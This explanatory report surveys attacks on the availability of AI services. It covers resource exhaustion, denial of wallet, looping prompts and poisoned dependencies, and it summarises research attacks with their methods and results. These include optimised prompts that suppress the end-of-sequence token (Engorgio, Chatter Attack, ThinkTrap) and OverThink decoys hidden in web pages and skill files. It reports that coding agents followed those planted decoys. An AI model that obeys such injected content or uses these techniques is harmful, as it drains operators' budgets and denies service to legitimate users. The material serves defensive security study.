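# Attacks on the availability of AI systems: resource exhaustion, looping prompts and poisoned dependencies

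## What does it take to make an AI service unavailable?

Availability is one of the three properties that computer security traditionally protects, along with confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and integrity (nobody tampers with data or programs). A service is available when its legitimate users can reach it and get an answer in a useful time. Attacks on availability are much older than AI. For example, an attacker can flood a web server with more requests than it can handle, so that real visitors wait or see an error page. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, let attackers do more harm with fewer requests, because one request can take hundreds of times as much computation as another that looks much the same from outside, and the operator often pays for that computation by the unit.

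This report distinguishes four harms. *Denial of service* makes a system too slow or unreachable for its legitimate users. *Denial of wallet* drives up the bill of a victim who pays per use, whether or not the service goes down. *Resource hijacking* diverts computing capacity to the attacker's own use, and is usually called LLMjacking when the attacker runs models on stolen credentials at the account owner's expense. *Loss of service through compromised software* requires no unusual request to the model. The attacker gets malicious code into a package or model file that the operator builds on, and the service stops because the code breaks it or because the operator has to shut it down to clean up and replace passwords and keys.

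In practice, the same attack can cause an outage or a higher bill, depending on how the operator runs its service. If the operator has a fixed set of machines, a burst of requests that need a lot of computation creates a queue and then an outage. If its cloud account adds machines automatically, the service stays up and the operator pays for the extra capacity. If the operator has also set a spending cap, the service goes down once spending reaches the cap.

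A service can also run out of capacity without an attack. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, when heavy traffic and higher than expected computing needs disrupted the service. Its only reference for this is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, so the details deserve little weight. The mechanism is ordinary, though, and an attacker tries to trigger it deliberately.

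### How a model serves a request

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. A token is roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list for its Claude models.

A model serves a request in two phases. In *prefill*, it reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In *decode*, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes a full pass through the model, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. A 32,000-token prompt therefore takes a single large pass, while a 32,000-token answer takes about 32,000 passes, one after another.

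The server cannot determine from the prompt how many of those runs a request will need. A request runs until the model emits a special *end-of-sequence token* or reaches the maximum context length, as *vAttention* (2024) describes. Providers also set a ceiling on output, and callers can usually choose a lower one. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a ceiling of 128,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company suggests as a starting point for most work. Below the ceiling, the length of the answer depends on when the model emits the end-of-sequence token, which an attacker can influence through the prompt.

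An open request also occupies memory. A model's attention layers relate each token to the ones before it. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, the server keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every attention layer. This store, the *KV cache*, grows by one entry per token, and the model rereads it at every decode step.

How much memory that takes depends heavily on the model's design. *vToken* (2026) calculates about 0.8 MB per token for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, an older open model from Meta (2 lists × 40 layers × 5,120 numbers × 2 bytes), which passes 25 GB at 32,000 tokens. Newer designs need far less, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 60 KB per token. Even so, long requests fill a server quickly. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) measured a 32,000-token request to a model from Google's Gemma 4 family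 and found that it held 3.29 GiB while the model was writing. A 15 GiB pool held only three such requests. A fourth did not fit, even though four would hold only 13.2 GiB in total, because a request briefly needs nearly twice its steady share during prefill (2,602 memory blocks against 1,349), and the server must have room for that peak before it can admit the request. At 64,000 tokens the pool held two. The paper's proposed, more compact layout made room for a fourth request at 32,000 tokens but no extra one at 64,000.

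Earlier serving software typically reserved enough cache memory for the longest possible sequence as soon as a request arrived, which wasted memory but made its use predictable. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced vLLM, an engine that reserves only what the prompt needs and allocates more blocks as the answer grows. Many engines now work this way. This saves a lot of memory, but the server admits each request without knowing how much memory it will end up using or how much it will affect other requests on the same machine.

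### Why output is the costly part

Prefill keeps the arithmetic units of a graphics processor (GPU, the chip that runs most models) fully busy. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that during decode the chip spends most of its time reading the model's weights and cache entries from memory. Prefill therefore draws high power for a short time, while decode draws less power over very many steps. Servers reduce the memory reads by decoding many requests as a batch, which lets them fetch the weights once per step for the whole batch, but they still have to fetch each request's own cache.

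Estimates agree that output tokens are more demanding than input tokens, but the size of the gap depends on the setting. *Inference economics of language models* estimates that providers should charge about three times as much for output as for input. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that each additional output token takes at least ten times as long as an additional input token, but this is for small vision-language models running on edge devices, so the figure does not carry over to a data centre. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input across its current models.

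For a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens, the cache ends up with S + T entries, so memory grows in proportion to total length. The number of cache reads grows faster, as the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) also notes. Step t reads roughly S + t entries, which adds up to about ST + T²/2 over the whole answer. With a 100-token prompt, a 300-token answer requires about 75,000 entry reads and a 32,000-token answer about 515 million. The second answer is 107 times as long but requires nearly 7,000 times as many reads.

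This overstates the difference in real running time, because in short sequences most of the traffic comes from the weights and little from the cache. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) fitted statistical models to measured compute time and energy and found that output length had a linear effect, while input length had both a linear and a squared effect. The two also interacted, so each output token took more time and energy when the prompt was long. On this evidence, the most demanding request combines a long prompt with a long answer.

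The number of requests is a poor measure of load. A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 18,000 output tokens a minute if each answer is 300 tokens long, and 1.92 million if each is 32,000.

### What a long answer costs

Providers bill by the token, so the asymmetry shows up in the price. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 100-token prompt that yields 32,000 tokens costs $0.0004 to read and $0.64 to answer, 1,600 times as much.

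| Request to Claude Opus 5.5 | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input cost | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, ordinary answer | 100 | 300 | $0.0004 | $0.006 |
| Short prompt, very long answer | 100 | 32,000 | $0.0004 | $0.64 |
| Short prompt, answer at the model's ceiling | 100 | 128,000 | $0.0004 | $2.56 |
| Long PDF, ordinary answer | 125,000 | 300 | $0.50 | $0.006 |
| Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session | 50,000 | 15,000 | $0.20 | $0.30 |

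Running time adds $0.08 to the coding session, for a total of $0.58. One runaway answer costs more than that hour of work. At three-quarters of a word per token, the answer would be about 24,000 words long. Anthropic warns, however, that its models since Opus 4.7 may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens, which would make the answer closer to 18,000 words.

*Amplification* is the ratio of the resources an attack consumes to some baseline. The 32,000-token answer has an amplification of 1,600 relative to the attacker's own input and 100 relative to the ordinary request in the table's first row. Both figures are correct, and papers on these attacks use one baseline or the other.

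Sixty-four cents is not much. It takes repetition to hurt: at 60 requests a minute the ordinary answers cost $0.38 a minute and the very long ones $38, or about $2,300 an hour. And the asymmetry only works as an attack if someone else is paying. An attacker with their own account, paying list price, has simply bought a great deal of text. The victim might be a company that has put a chatbot on its public website and pays the provider for every visitor's tokens. It might be a provider that sells a flat monthly subscription or a free tier, and so absorbs the computing itself, or the owner of a stolen key. (List price is also not the provider's own cost, which providers do not generally publish.)

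### Agents and the software around the model

An *agent* is a system in which a model acts in repeated steps. At each step the model writes a *tool call*, such as a web search or a command to run. Ordinary software carries out the call, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. Anthropic bills tool descriptions, calls and results as tokens. It charges a further $10 per thousand web searches, and the search results count as input again in later turns of the conversation. Discounts for text that the provider has already processed reduce the cost of this repetition. On Opus 5.5, a cached token costs a twentieth of the normal input price.

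Output costs more than input per token, but an agent can read so much more than it writes that input becomes the larger expense. Anthropic estimates that a 500 kB research paper comes to about 125,000 tokens, so having an agent fetch one costs about 50 cents in input alone.

Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and *indirect prompt injection* exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in content that the model will fetch, such as a web page or a tool result, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no account with the service and never sends it a request, because the victim's own agent sends the requests on the victim's budget.

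An AI service relies on a good deal of conventional software besides the model, most of it written by other people. A *dependency* is a package that other software needs. Installing one often brings in the packages it needs in turn, called *transitive dependencies*, which the operator may never have heard of. Packages come from a *package registry*, a public store such as PyPI for Python. An install command that names no exact version generally fetches the newest compatible release, whatever it contains. *Pinning* prevents this by fixing the exact version of every dependency and ideally its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

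Packages reach the registry through a *release pipeline*, the automated steps that test, build, sign and publish a new version. The pipeline needs permission to publish, so anyone who takes control of it or steals its credentials can issue a malicious version under the project's real name, and users who trust the project will install it.

An *AI gateway* is software that routes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. Applications then don't have to handle their own keys, and switching providers is easy. But if the gateway fails, every application can lose access to every provider at once, and an attacker can steal all the keys in one theft.

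### Two standard definitions

Security teams mostly take their vocabulary for these attacks from two bodies. One is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, including a top ten for applications built on language models. In the 2025 edition of that list, the entry on denial of service became "unbounded consumption". *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a summary by the security vendor Tenable, describes the change as an expansion to cover denial of wallet and resource-intensive queries.

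OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes a weakness in applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one use of a model). The consequences can be denial of service, economic loss, model theft or degraded service. The entry covers floods of inputs, inputs that overrun the model's context window and unusually demanding queries, but three of its seven examples concern copying a model or extracting information about it, which has little to do with availability. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists unbounded consumption sixth in the 2026 edition.

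OWASP's term describes a flaw in the application. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues what attackers do, and its ATLAS catalogue covers attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* entry applies when adversaries deliberately drive a victim's AI services beyond normal operating capacity in order to raise the cost of running them. It has three sub-techniques:

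- MITRE's *Excessive Queries* covers sheer volume: large numbers of normal or simple requests, which automation makes easy to send.
- MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers requests that are individually heavy, through long inputs, extremely long outputs or prompts that call for complex reasoning. MITRE notes that a few of these may be harder to detect and block than a flood.
- MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers agents that an attacker has pushed into needless tool calls or into delegating tasks to themselves in a loop, often by prompt injection or by tampering with the data a tool returns.

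ATLAS separates cost harvesting from resource hijacking by who benefits from the computing. A hijacker uses it, while a cost harvester only wants the victim to pay for it. The line between cost harvesting and MITRE's *Denial of AI Service*, a separate technique, is less clear. The Denial of AI Service entry covers floods of requests meant to degrade or shut down a service, but it also mentions inputs crafted to cause useless computation. The cost harvesting entry lists saturated queues and unavailability among its effects. The two techniques differ in intent, which a victim may be unable to establish from a usage log.

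OWASP lists an outage caused by a malicious package under Supply Chain, which covers the integrity of training data, models and deployment platforms. Such an outage fits neither unbounded consumption nor cost harvesting.

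## How can a single prompt make a model write without stopping?

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token, and the serving software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. If the end-of-sequence token has a 1 in 300 chance at every step, answers average about 300 tokens and only about 4% of them exceed 1,000. If a prompt lowers that chance to 1 in 30,000, about 97% exceed 1,000. Real probabilities vary from step to step, but this effect is why attackers concentrate on the end-of-sequence token. The attack is hard because the token's probability has to stay low for thousands of steps, and the answer ends the first time the token is drawn.

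### Sponge examples and translation models

The earliest attacks targeted more than output length. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, looked for ordinary-sized inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network uses more energy. Language models were more vulnerable because unfamiliar text splits into more tokens. In the team's example, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" makes 4 tokens, the same word with one typing error makes 7, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes makes 16. A translation model of that period used every input token to produce each output token, so extra tokens in both the input and the output multiplied the work.

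How an attacker finds such inputs depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the model's parameters (a *white-box* attack) can compute gradients, which show how each change to the input would alter the result. An attacker who can only send queries and time the answers (a *black-box* attack) can use a genetic algorithm, which starts from random inputs, keeps the slowest, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that the better this search works, the longer the target takes to answer each query, so the total time can become prohibitive. An attacker who cannot measure anything has to reuse inputs found on another model.

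Sponge examples frequently raised the energy use and latency of language models by a factor of 30. The effect on image models was weaker. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase is so large largely because the baseline was so short. Six seconds is a long wait for a translation, but an attacker would need many such requests to bring a service down, and the team assumed that the attacker faced no rate limit.

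Later attacks on translation models directly targeted the point where the model stops writing. Zhang and colleagues describe two in their survey, TranSlowDown (2021) and NMTSloth (2022). Both made small changes to the input sentence to delay the end-of-sequence token until the translation approached its maximum length.

### Lowering the probability of stopping

Translation models of that kind use one part to read the input and another to write the output. Most chatbots run on a single network that continues a text, and they cope better with typing errors. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed an attack for these newer models, called Engorgio, in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*. The attack needs white-box access.

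Engorgio starts with a random text as long as the model's length limit. The attacker does not adjust the tokens themselves, because a text cannot contain 40% of one word and 60% of another. Instead, each position holds a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the attacker adjusts the weights by gradient, for up to 300 steps. The main quantity to minimise is the *end-of-sequence escape loss*:

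L = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_S

Here S is the length limit, and pᵢ is the probability that the model would stop after position i. The attacker cannot know in advance where the model would stop, so the loss penalises the probability of stopping at every position. A second loss favours text that the model would predict, which ties the opening to what follows. This matters because the attacker sends only the first 32 tokens and the model has to produce the rest. The weights usually settle on one token per position, and the finished prompt looks like gibberish. Making one for LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, took about 165 seconds on a single high-end GPU, and the attacker can reuse it indefinitely.

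Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. The table shows some of them. The lengths are averages and include the prompt.

| Model | Length limit | Ordinary prompts (tokens) | Engorgio (tokens) | Runs that reached the limit, ordinary → Engorgio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, base | 1,024 | 819 | 1,024 | 69% → 100% |
| LLaMA-30B, base | 2,048 | 622 | 2,019 | 12% → 95% |
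| Koala-7B, chat | 1,024 | 358 | 1,024 | 6% → 100% |
| Vicuna-7B, chat | 1,024 | 313 | 789 | 0% → 60% |
| Samantha-7B, chat | 1,024 | 232 | 944 | 2% → 89% |
| Samantha-7B, chat | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 2% → 95% |

The base models have learned only to continue text, so they ramble even without an attack. The attack could therefore lengthen LLaMA-2-7B's output by at most 25%. Developers have trained the chat models to answer questions, which teaches them to finish, so the attack had much more room to lengthen their output.

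The two Samantha rows show how much the reported increase in output length depends on the length limit. The attack lengthened the output about fourfold with a limit of 1,024 tokens and nearly thirteenfold with a limit of 4,096. An operator's output cap therefore limits how long this kind of attack can make a response, and a reported multiple is hard to interpret without knowing the cap used.

Asking for a longer answer did not work on most of the chat models, and Samantha's output at the lower limit fell to 82 tokens. Sponge examples of the same length as the Engorgio prompts drove Alpaca, another chat model, to 834 tokens, compared with 954 for Engorgio, but left Samantha's output below its ordinary length. Dong and colleagues call sponge examples ineffective against modern models, which is a slightly stronger claim than their numbers support.

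Engorgio's success also depends on *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The attack worked best on the chat models at 0.1, where a model nearly always picks the most probable token. At 0.7, the average reply dropped from 944 tokens to 406 for Samantha and from 1,022 to 514 for StableLM, another open model. Replies tended to be either close to the limit or very short, sometimes just a statement that the model did not understand. Building the prompt around a readable preface that encouraged a long reply raised StableLM's average back to 885 tokens.

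### Long answers that stay on the subject

An answer can also run on while staying on the task. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call this *overthinking* if the model can still stop normally. They call it *unbounded drift* when neither the task nor the normal stopping process controls the output any longer, which usually produces a loop. Length alone does not distinguish the two, and one can turn into the other. In that case, they classify the attack by whatever mainly keeps the text going. They classify Engorgio as drift.

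Crabs, also called AutoDoS, is an overthinking attack. The attacker breaks a question into a tree of sub-questions, so that a complete answer has to cover every branch. Two levels with five branches each call for 25 separate answers. The attacker only needs to be able to send prompts, and the prompt asks for work that the model is built to do. Zhang and colleagues rate the method as effective at lengthening output, although several of them also worked on Crabs. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) say in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* that it greatly increases latency across models. The attack is not guaranteed to work, because a model can always answer the branches briefly and finish.

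In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) target reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and so give attackers extra text to lengthen. They argue that a particular long output is a poor optimisation target, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length and one wrong token can make the output diverge. They instead optimise a 20-token prefix to make the model open its reply with a short phrase of hesitation, which is easy to induce because such phrases are common in normal reasoning.

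An opening phrase does not by itself affect text thousands of tokens later. Miao and colleagues found that, in failed attempts, the tokens after words such as "wait" and "alternative" attended only weakly to the opening phrase. They therefore added one loss that strengthens this attention and another that raises the *entropy* of the model's predictions, spreading probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Entropy normally falls as the model closes in on an answer. They also prove a lower bound on expected length, but the proof assumes that stronger attention and higher entropy keep the end-of-sequence probability low. The experiments give better support, since removing either loss weakened the attack.

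The team tested three open models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The table gives average output tokens without and with the white-box attack.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b (a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 424 → 13,346 (31.5×) | 1,271 → 9,578 (7.5×) | 411 → 7,429 (18×) |
| QwQ-32b (from Alibaba) | 991 → 3,298 (3.3×) | 3,007 → 5,303 (1.8×) | 3,956 → 6,915 (1.7×) |
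| gpt-oss-20b (from OpenAI) | 253 → 1,980 (7.8×) | 390 → 1,893 (4.9×) | 113 → 911 (8.1×) |

The 31.5 in the paper's abstract is the largest of nine results, whose median is 7.5. QwQ-32b already writes at length without an attack, and its output grew the least. On R1-7b, the average time per GSM8K question rose from 4.7 to 105 seconds. At Opus 5.5's output price, an answer of 13,346 tokens would cost 27 cents instead of just under one cent.

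R1-7b's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell, from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because many answers ran out of budget before reaching a conclusion. By the survey's criteria, Chatter Attack therefore starts as overthinking and often turns into drift.

A black-box version replaces gradients with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier queries to choose the next prefix to try. Its output reached 7,847 tokens on R1-7b with GSM8K, 18.5 times the normal length. The attack is not strictly black-box, because the search scores each prefix by the probabilities the model assigns to particular tokens. The attacker therefore needs a service that returns probabilities along with the text.

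### Why repetition reinforces itself

Many drifting answers end up repeating the same words. LoopLLM, another attack that Zhang and colleagues cover, uses entropy to guide its search for prompts that start such loops. A model in a loop assigns nearly all the probability to the next token in the cycle, so its entropy is low. Chatter Attack raises entropy instead, which suggests that there is more than one way to get a long answer. Computing entropy requires the model's full set of next-token probabilities. Anyone who downloads an open model has these, but commercial services generally return only some of them, if any.

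Xu and colleagues (2022), whose work the survey reviews, found that after a model's first repetitions, the probability that it will produce the same content again rises quickly. Each copy is more evidence that the text is repetitive, so continuing the pattern becomes the best prediction. Fu and colleagues (2021) described a similar effect with single tokens. Some tokens are likely to follow many others, so generation keeps returning to them. Researchers call such a state an *attractor*.

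Repetition arises partly from *induction heads*, components of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) identified neurons associated with repetition, with those in the middle layers detecting a repeated pattern and those in higher layers amplifying the copying. Doan and colleagues (2025) found that these neurons often act on signals from induction heads. Developers cannot simply remove induction heads, because the same heads help a model pick up patterns from its prompt.

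The loop also makes the end-of-sequence token unlikely. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the next token in the cycle has a probability of 99.9%, the end-of-sequence token has at most 0.1%. A low temperature shrinks that remainder further. This would help explain why a prompt only has to keep the model writing until it starts to repeat itself, after which the loop continues on its own.

Researchers are less sure what starts a loop without an attacker. Ivgi and colleagues (2024) interpret repetition as a fallback in which a model with no plausible continuation repeats earlier text, which is at least predictable. Others focus on training. Welleck and colleagues (2019) added a penalty for repetition to the training objective, but Lin and colleagues (2021) argued that such penalties may not fully correct the underlying probabilities. Zhang and colleagues caution that most of this work concerns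 ordinary text models. Reasoning models can also fall into cycles of repeated reflection, and researchers understand the mechanism behind those cycles much less well.

### The over-generation benchmark

The results are hard to compare because each team chose its own models and limits. In December 2025 Manu and colleagues published a benchmark for attacks in which the attacker can only send prompts and see the replies. Its main measure, the *Over-Generation Factor*, is the number of tokens the model writes divided by the size of its context window. A *stall* is a run that reaches the test's length cap without producing an end-of-sequence token.

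The first attacker, EOGen, evolves prompts of three to seven tokens drawn from English words, rewarding those that produce long replies. The second, RL-GOAL, trains a small neural network by trial and error against Llama-2-7B to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens. RL-GOAL is the stronger attack but takes much more compute to train. The table shows its results over 1,000 runs per model, alongside each model's results without a prefix.

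| Model | Over-Generation Factor | Runs that filled the context window | Stall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 → 2.70 | 16.4% → 79.4% | 2.3% → 46.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.36 → 2.04 | 12.8% → 88.2% | 0.2% → 28.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B, base | 0.82 → 1.52 | 20.8% → 72.9% | 1.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.09 → 0.50 | 0.5% → 35.2% | 0% → 0% |

The share of runs that filled the window is the most practical of these columns. The benchmark let the models write past the window, up to 16,384 tokens, which is four times the window of Phi-3 and the Llama models and eight times that of Pythia. Most operators would have cut off a run with a factor of 2.70 long before it got that far. The larger multiple also makes it harder for Pythia to stall than for the other models.

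Llama-2-13B-chat was the hardest model to exhaust, with no stalls. It is the only Llama in the test with chat training and also the largest model, so the benchmark cannot show which of the two protected it. Dong and colleagues found chat models harder to optimise against than base models, which suggests that the training did.

EOGen's results show why attacks like this should be compared with random words. On Phi-3 it reached a factor of 1.39, against 0.51 for a few random words and 0.27 for ordinary instructions. On Llama-2-7B it reached 0.47, against 0.42 for random words, and on DeepSeek-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter base model for programming, it reached 0.49, against 0.50. Manu and colleagues write that EOGen outdid every baseline across the models, but their figures clearly support this only for Phi-3. A base model given a few unconnected words has no question to answer and no obvious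 place to stop, so it may run on whichever words are used.

The factor will be less useful for newer models. Phi-3 averaged 11,061 output tokens under RL-GOAL. On a model with a 128,000-token window, the same output would give a factor of 0.09, even though the operator would pay for just as many tokens.

### How far the results carry

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can prepare a prompt on a similar model and hope that it transfers. Dong and colleagues tested this between related models. Prompts made on Vicuna pushed Koala to its output limit in 96% of runs, compared with 6% for ordinary prompts. Prompts made on LLaMA-7B, the base model for both, did so in only 21% of runs, while prompts made on Koala itself did so in 100%. Between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, transferred prompts hit the limit about 60% of the time in both directions. All of these models are closely related, so the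 test was an easy one. Dong and colleagues exclude OpenAI's closed models, which charge per token, from the scope of their attack.

Older attacks also work less well on newer models. In tests by Miao and colleagues, Engorgio raised R1-7b's average GSM8K answer from 424 to just 569 tokens. They are a rival team with an interest in a weak baseline, and Engorgio targeted models that do not reason at length, but a drop from thirteenfold to 1.3-fold is hard to attribute to that alone. Chatter Attack, by contrast, was less effective in its creators' tests on conversational models without explicit reasoning, and they say it would need new target phrases and trigger words for those models.

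Most of the evidence comes from small open models. The models Engorgio targeted date from 2019 to 2023, and the largest had 30 billion parameters. The largest in Chatter Attack's main tests had 32 billion. Manu and colleagues tested nothing above 13 billion and say they do not know whether their findings hold for frontier models, longer context windows or a provider's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that white-box methods dominate the field, particularly for drift, and that researchers rarely compare one generation of models with the next. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether better training is making models less vulnerable.

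The laboratory conditions are most realistic when a company hosts an open model, because the attacker can download the same parameters, build a prompt offline and send it to any service that runs the model. The hidden instructions that a company places before the user's text protect some models better than others. When Dong and colleagues added a translation instruction that the attacker did not know about, Engorgio still drove LLaMA-30B to its output limit in 96% of runs, but on OPT-1.3B, a much smaller model from Meta, the rate fell from 94% to 58%. Dong and colleagues also point out that many free and subscription services mainly limit the number of requests, which does little to prevent long answers.

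## Why are reasoning models easier to exhaust?

An ordinary chat model usually stops after a few hundred tokens, so an attacker has to suppress its end-of-sequence token to make it write at length. A reasoning model is designed to write at length, working through a problem in *reasoning tokens* before it answers. The number of these tokens is not fixed in advance, so an attacker can cause a long computation by giving the model a problem that takes a long time to work out, without disturbing its normal stopping behaviour.

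Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_rp + L_out)

where the three lengths are those of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and κ is the cost per token. One κ for all tokens is crude, since output costs more than input, but on hard tasks the reasoning term is by far the largest. It is also the term that users see least. OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the raw reasoning tokens, according to Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost without the reader noticing.

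A short, legitimate question can require a lot of reasoning. Kumar and colleagues gave several kinds of problem to three early reasoning models (OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and DeepSeek-R1) and counted the reasoning tokens. Sudoku puzzles took 21,080 on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 and a set of quantum problems took only 1,464. How hard a problem is for people is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use. The team hypothesizes that reasoning models check their steps and go back when they find a mistake. A Sudoku has many small steps the model can check, so it would go back often. When the model cannot tell whether a step is right, it would go back less often and finish sooner.

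### A decoy in somebody else's web page

OverThink is a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides a demanding problem, the *decoy*, in a web page, document or code repository that an application will retrieve. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model solves the decoy as well as answering. The attacker must be able to query the target model, or a similar one, while preparing the decoy. After that, every user whose question retrieves that source triggers the attack at the operator's expense.

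The attacker tries to choose a text z* that maximises the expected number of reasoning tokens for a question q while keeping the answer about the same as with the original text, since a wrong answer would prompt a complaint. Kumar and colleagues mostly used Markov decision processes as decoys. These textbook exercises about a system that moves between states and collects rewards require a lot of checkable arithmetic.

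The attacker improves the decoy by trial and error. The same decoy produces a different token count on each run, so the search averages the logarithm of the count over several runs to keep one unusually long run from distorting the score. The attacker then shows some of the best decoys to a language model and asks for new variants. The attacker also has to give the target model a plausible reason to solve the decoy, because models tended to ignore a bare order to solve a problem without mentioning it. Attackers succeeded by making some trivial feature of the answer depend on the result. This leaves a small trace in the answer, as in one example that correctly says no human has landed on Mars and then adds "in a fun twist, true".

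The main comparison tested nine models with a generic decoy that fits any page. The table shows average reasoning tokens without and with the decoy for six of the models. SQuAD pairs simple questions with short Wikipedia passages, FreshQA uses whole articles, and the murder mysteries require several steps of deduction.

| Model | SQuAD | FreshQA | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
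| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |
| Mistral's reasoning model | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 800 → 3,980 (5×) |

The headline multiple of 46 comes from the easiest questions. The injected text is only about 330 tokens long, but on o1 the decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on every dataset, about what one would expect if the model solved the same exercise each time. Because the increase is roughly constant, the multiple shrinks as the user's question gets harder, and the number of added tokens is a better measure of harm. If Claude Opus 5.5 behaved like o1, 7,000 extra tokens would cost 14 cents, and a poisoned page that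 an application fetched 10,000 times would cost the application's operator $1,400.

Accuracy rose or fell by a few points on most models, but Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, which a user might notice over time.

The decoys in the table are weaker than the best ones because optimising them for every model was too expensive. On GPT-5 with FreshQA, optimisation raised the generic decoy's effect from 3,600 tokens to 11,900. Writing the decoy into the subject of the page, so that it seems relevant to the answer, raised it further, to 15,500. The strongest version was also easier to notice on DeepSeek-R1, where accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and some answers began discussing the decoy.

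Kumar and colleagues also put decoys into the files that coding agents read. Decoys were most effective in a *skill* file, which contains instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. OpenCode, an open-source agent running the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, went from 722 reasoning tokens to 9,175. OpenAI's Codex went from 186 to 795, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 225 to 622. (The abstract gives a maximum of 17× for coding agents, but the largest average in the results is 12.7×.) Claude Code's output also rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545 because it wrote extra files to solve the decoy, so reasoning tokens alone understate the effect. Every finished program still passed its tests.

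### Searching with nothing but queries

Most of the attacks on the end-of-sequence token needed access to the model's parameters or its token probabilities. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only send text to a commercial service and count the tokens that come back. The attacker pays for those tokens, so the search for a prompt that produces long output has to be cheap, and the service limits how many requests each user can send.

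Searching over prompts directly is hard because changing one word can change the output length abruptly. ThinkTrap therefore searches over a short list of numbers and turns each list into a prompt:

1. The search draws a batch of candidate lists, each with 20 numbers.
2. A fixed random matrix expands each list into the much longer list that would represent a 20-token prompt inside a language model (about 82,000 numbers if the model uses 4,096 per token).
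3. For each position, the software looks up the nearest real token in the vocabulary of a public model, which stands in for the hidden vocabulary of the target.
4. The attacker sends the resulting prompts to the target and records the length of each reply.
5. The search moves towards the lists that gave the longest replies, adjusts how widely it explores in each direction, and draws a new batch.

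ThinkTrap can find prompts that work without an explanation of why they do, and none is known. Li and colleagues tested it on eight models in June and July 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, a model they list as GPT-o4 and the small Llama 3.2, which does not reason before answering. On four of them, a search budget of 10,000 output tokens was enough to find a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens. At the prices of the time, that cost about 10 cents on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1. The other models needed up to 100,000 tokens, or about 44 cents on GPT-o4. With a small budget, ThinkTrap produced longer output than four older black-box methods on seven of the eight models.

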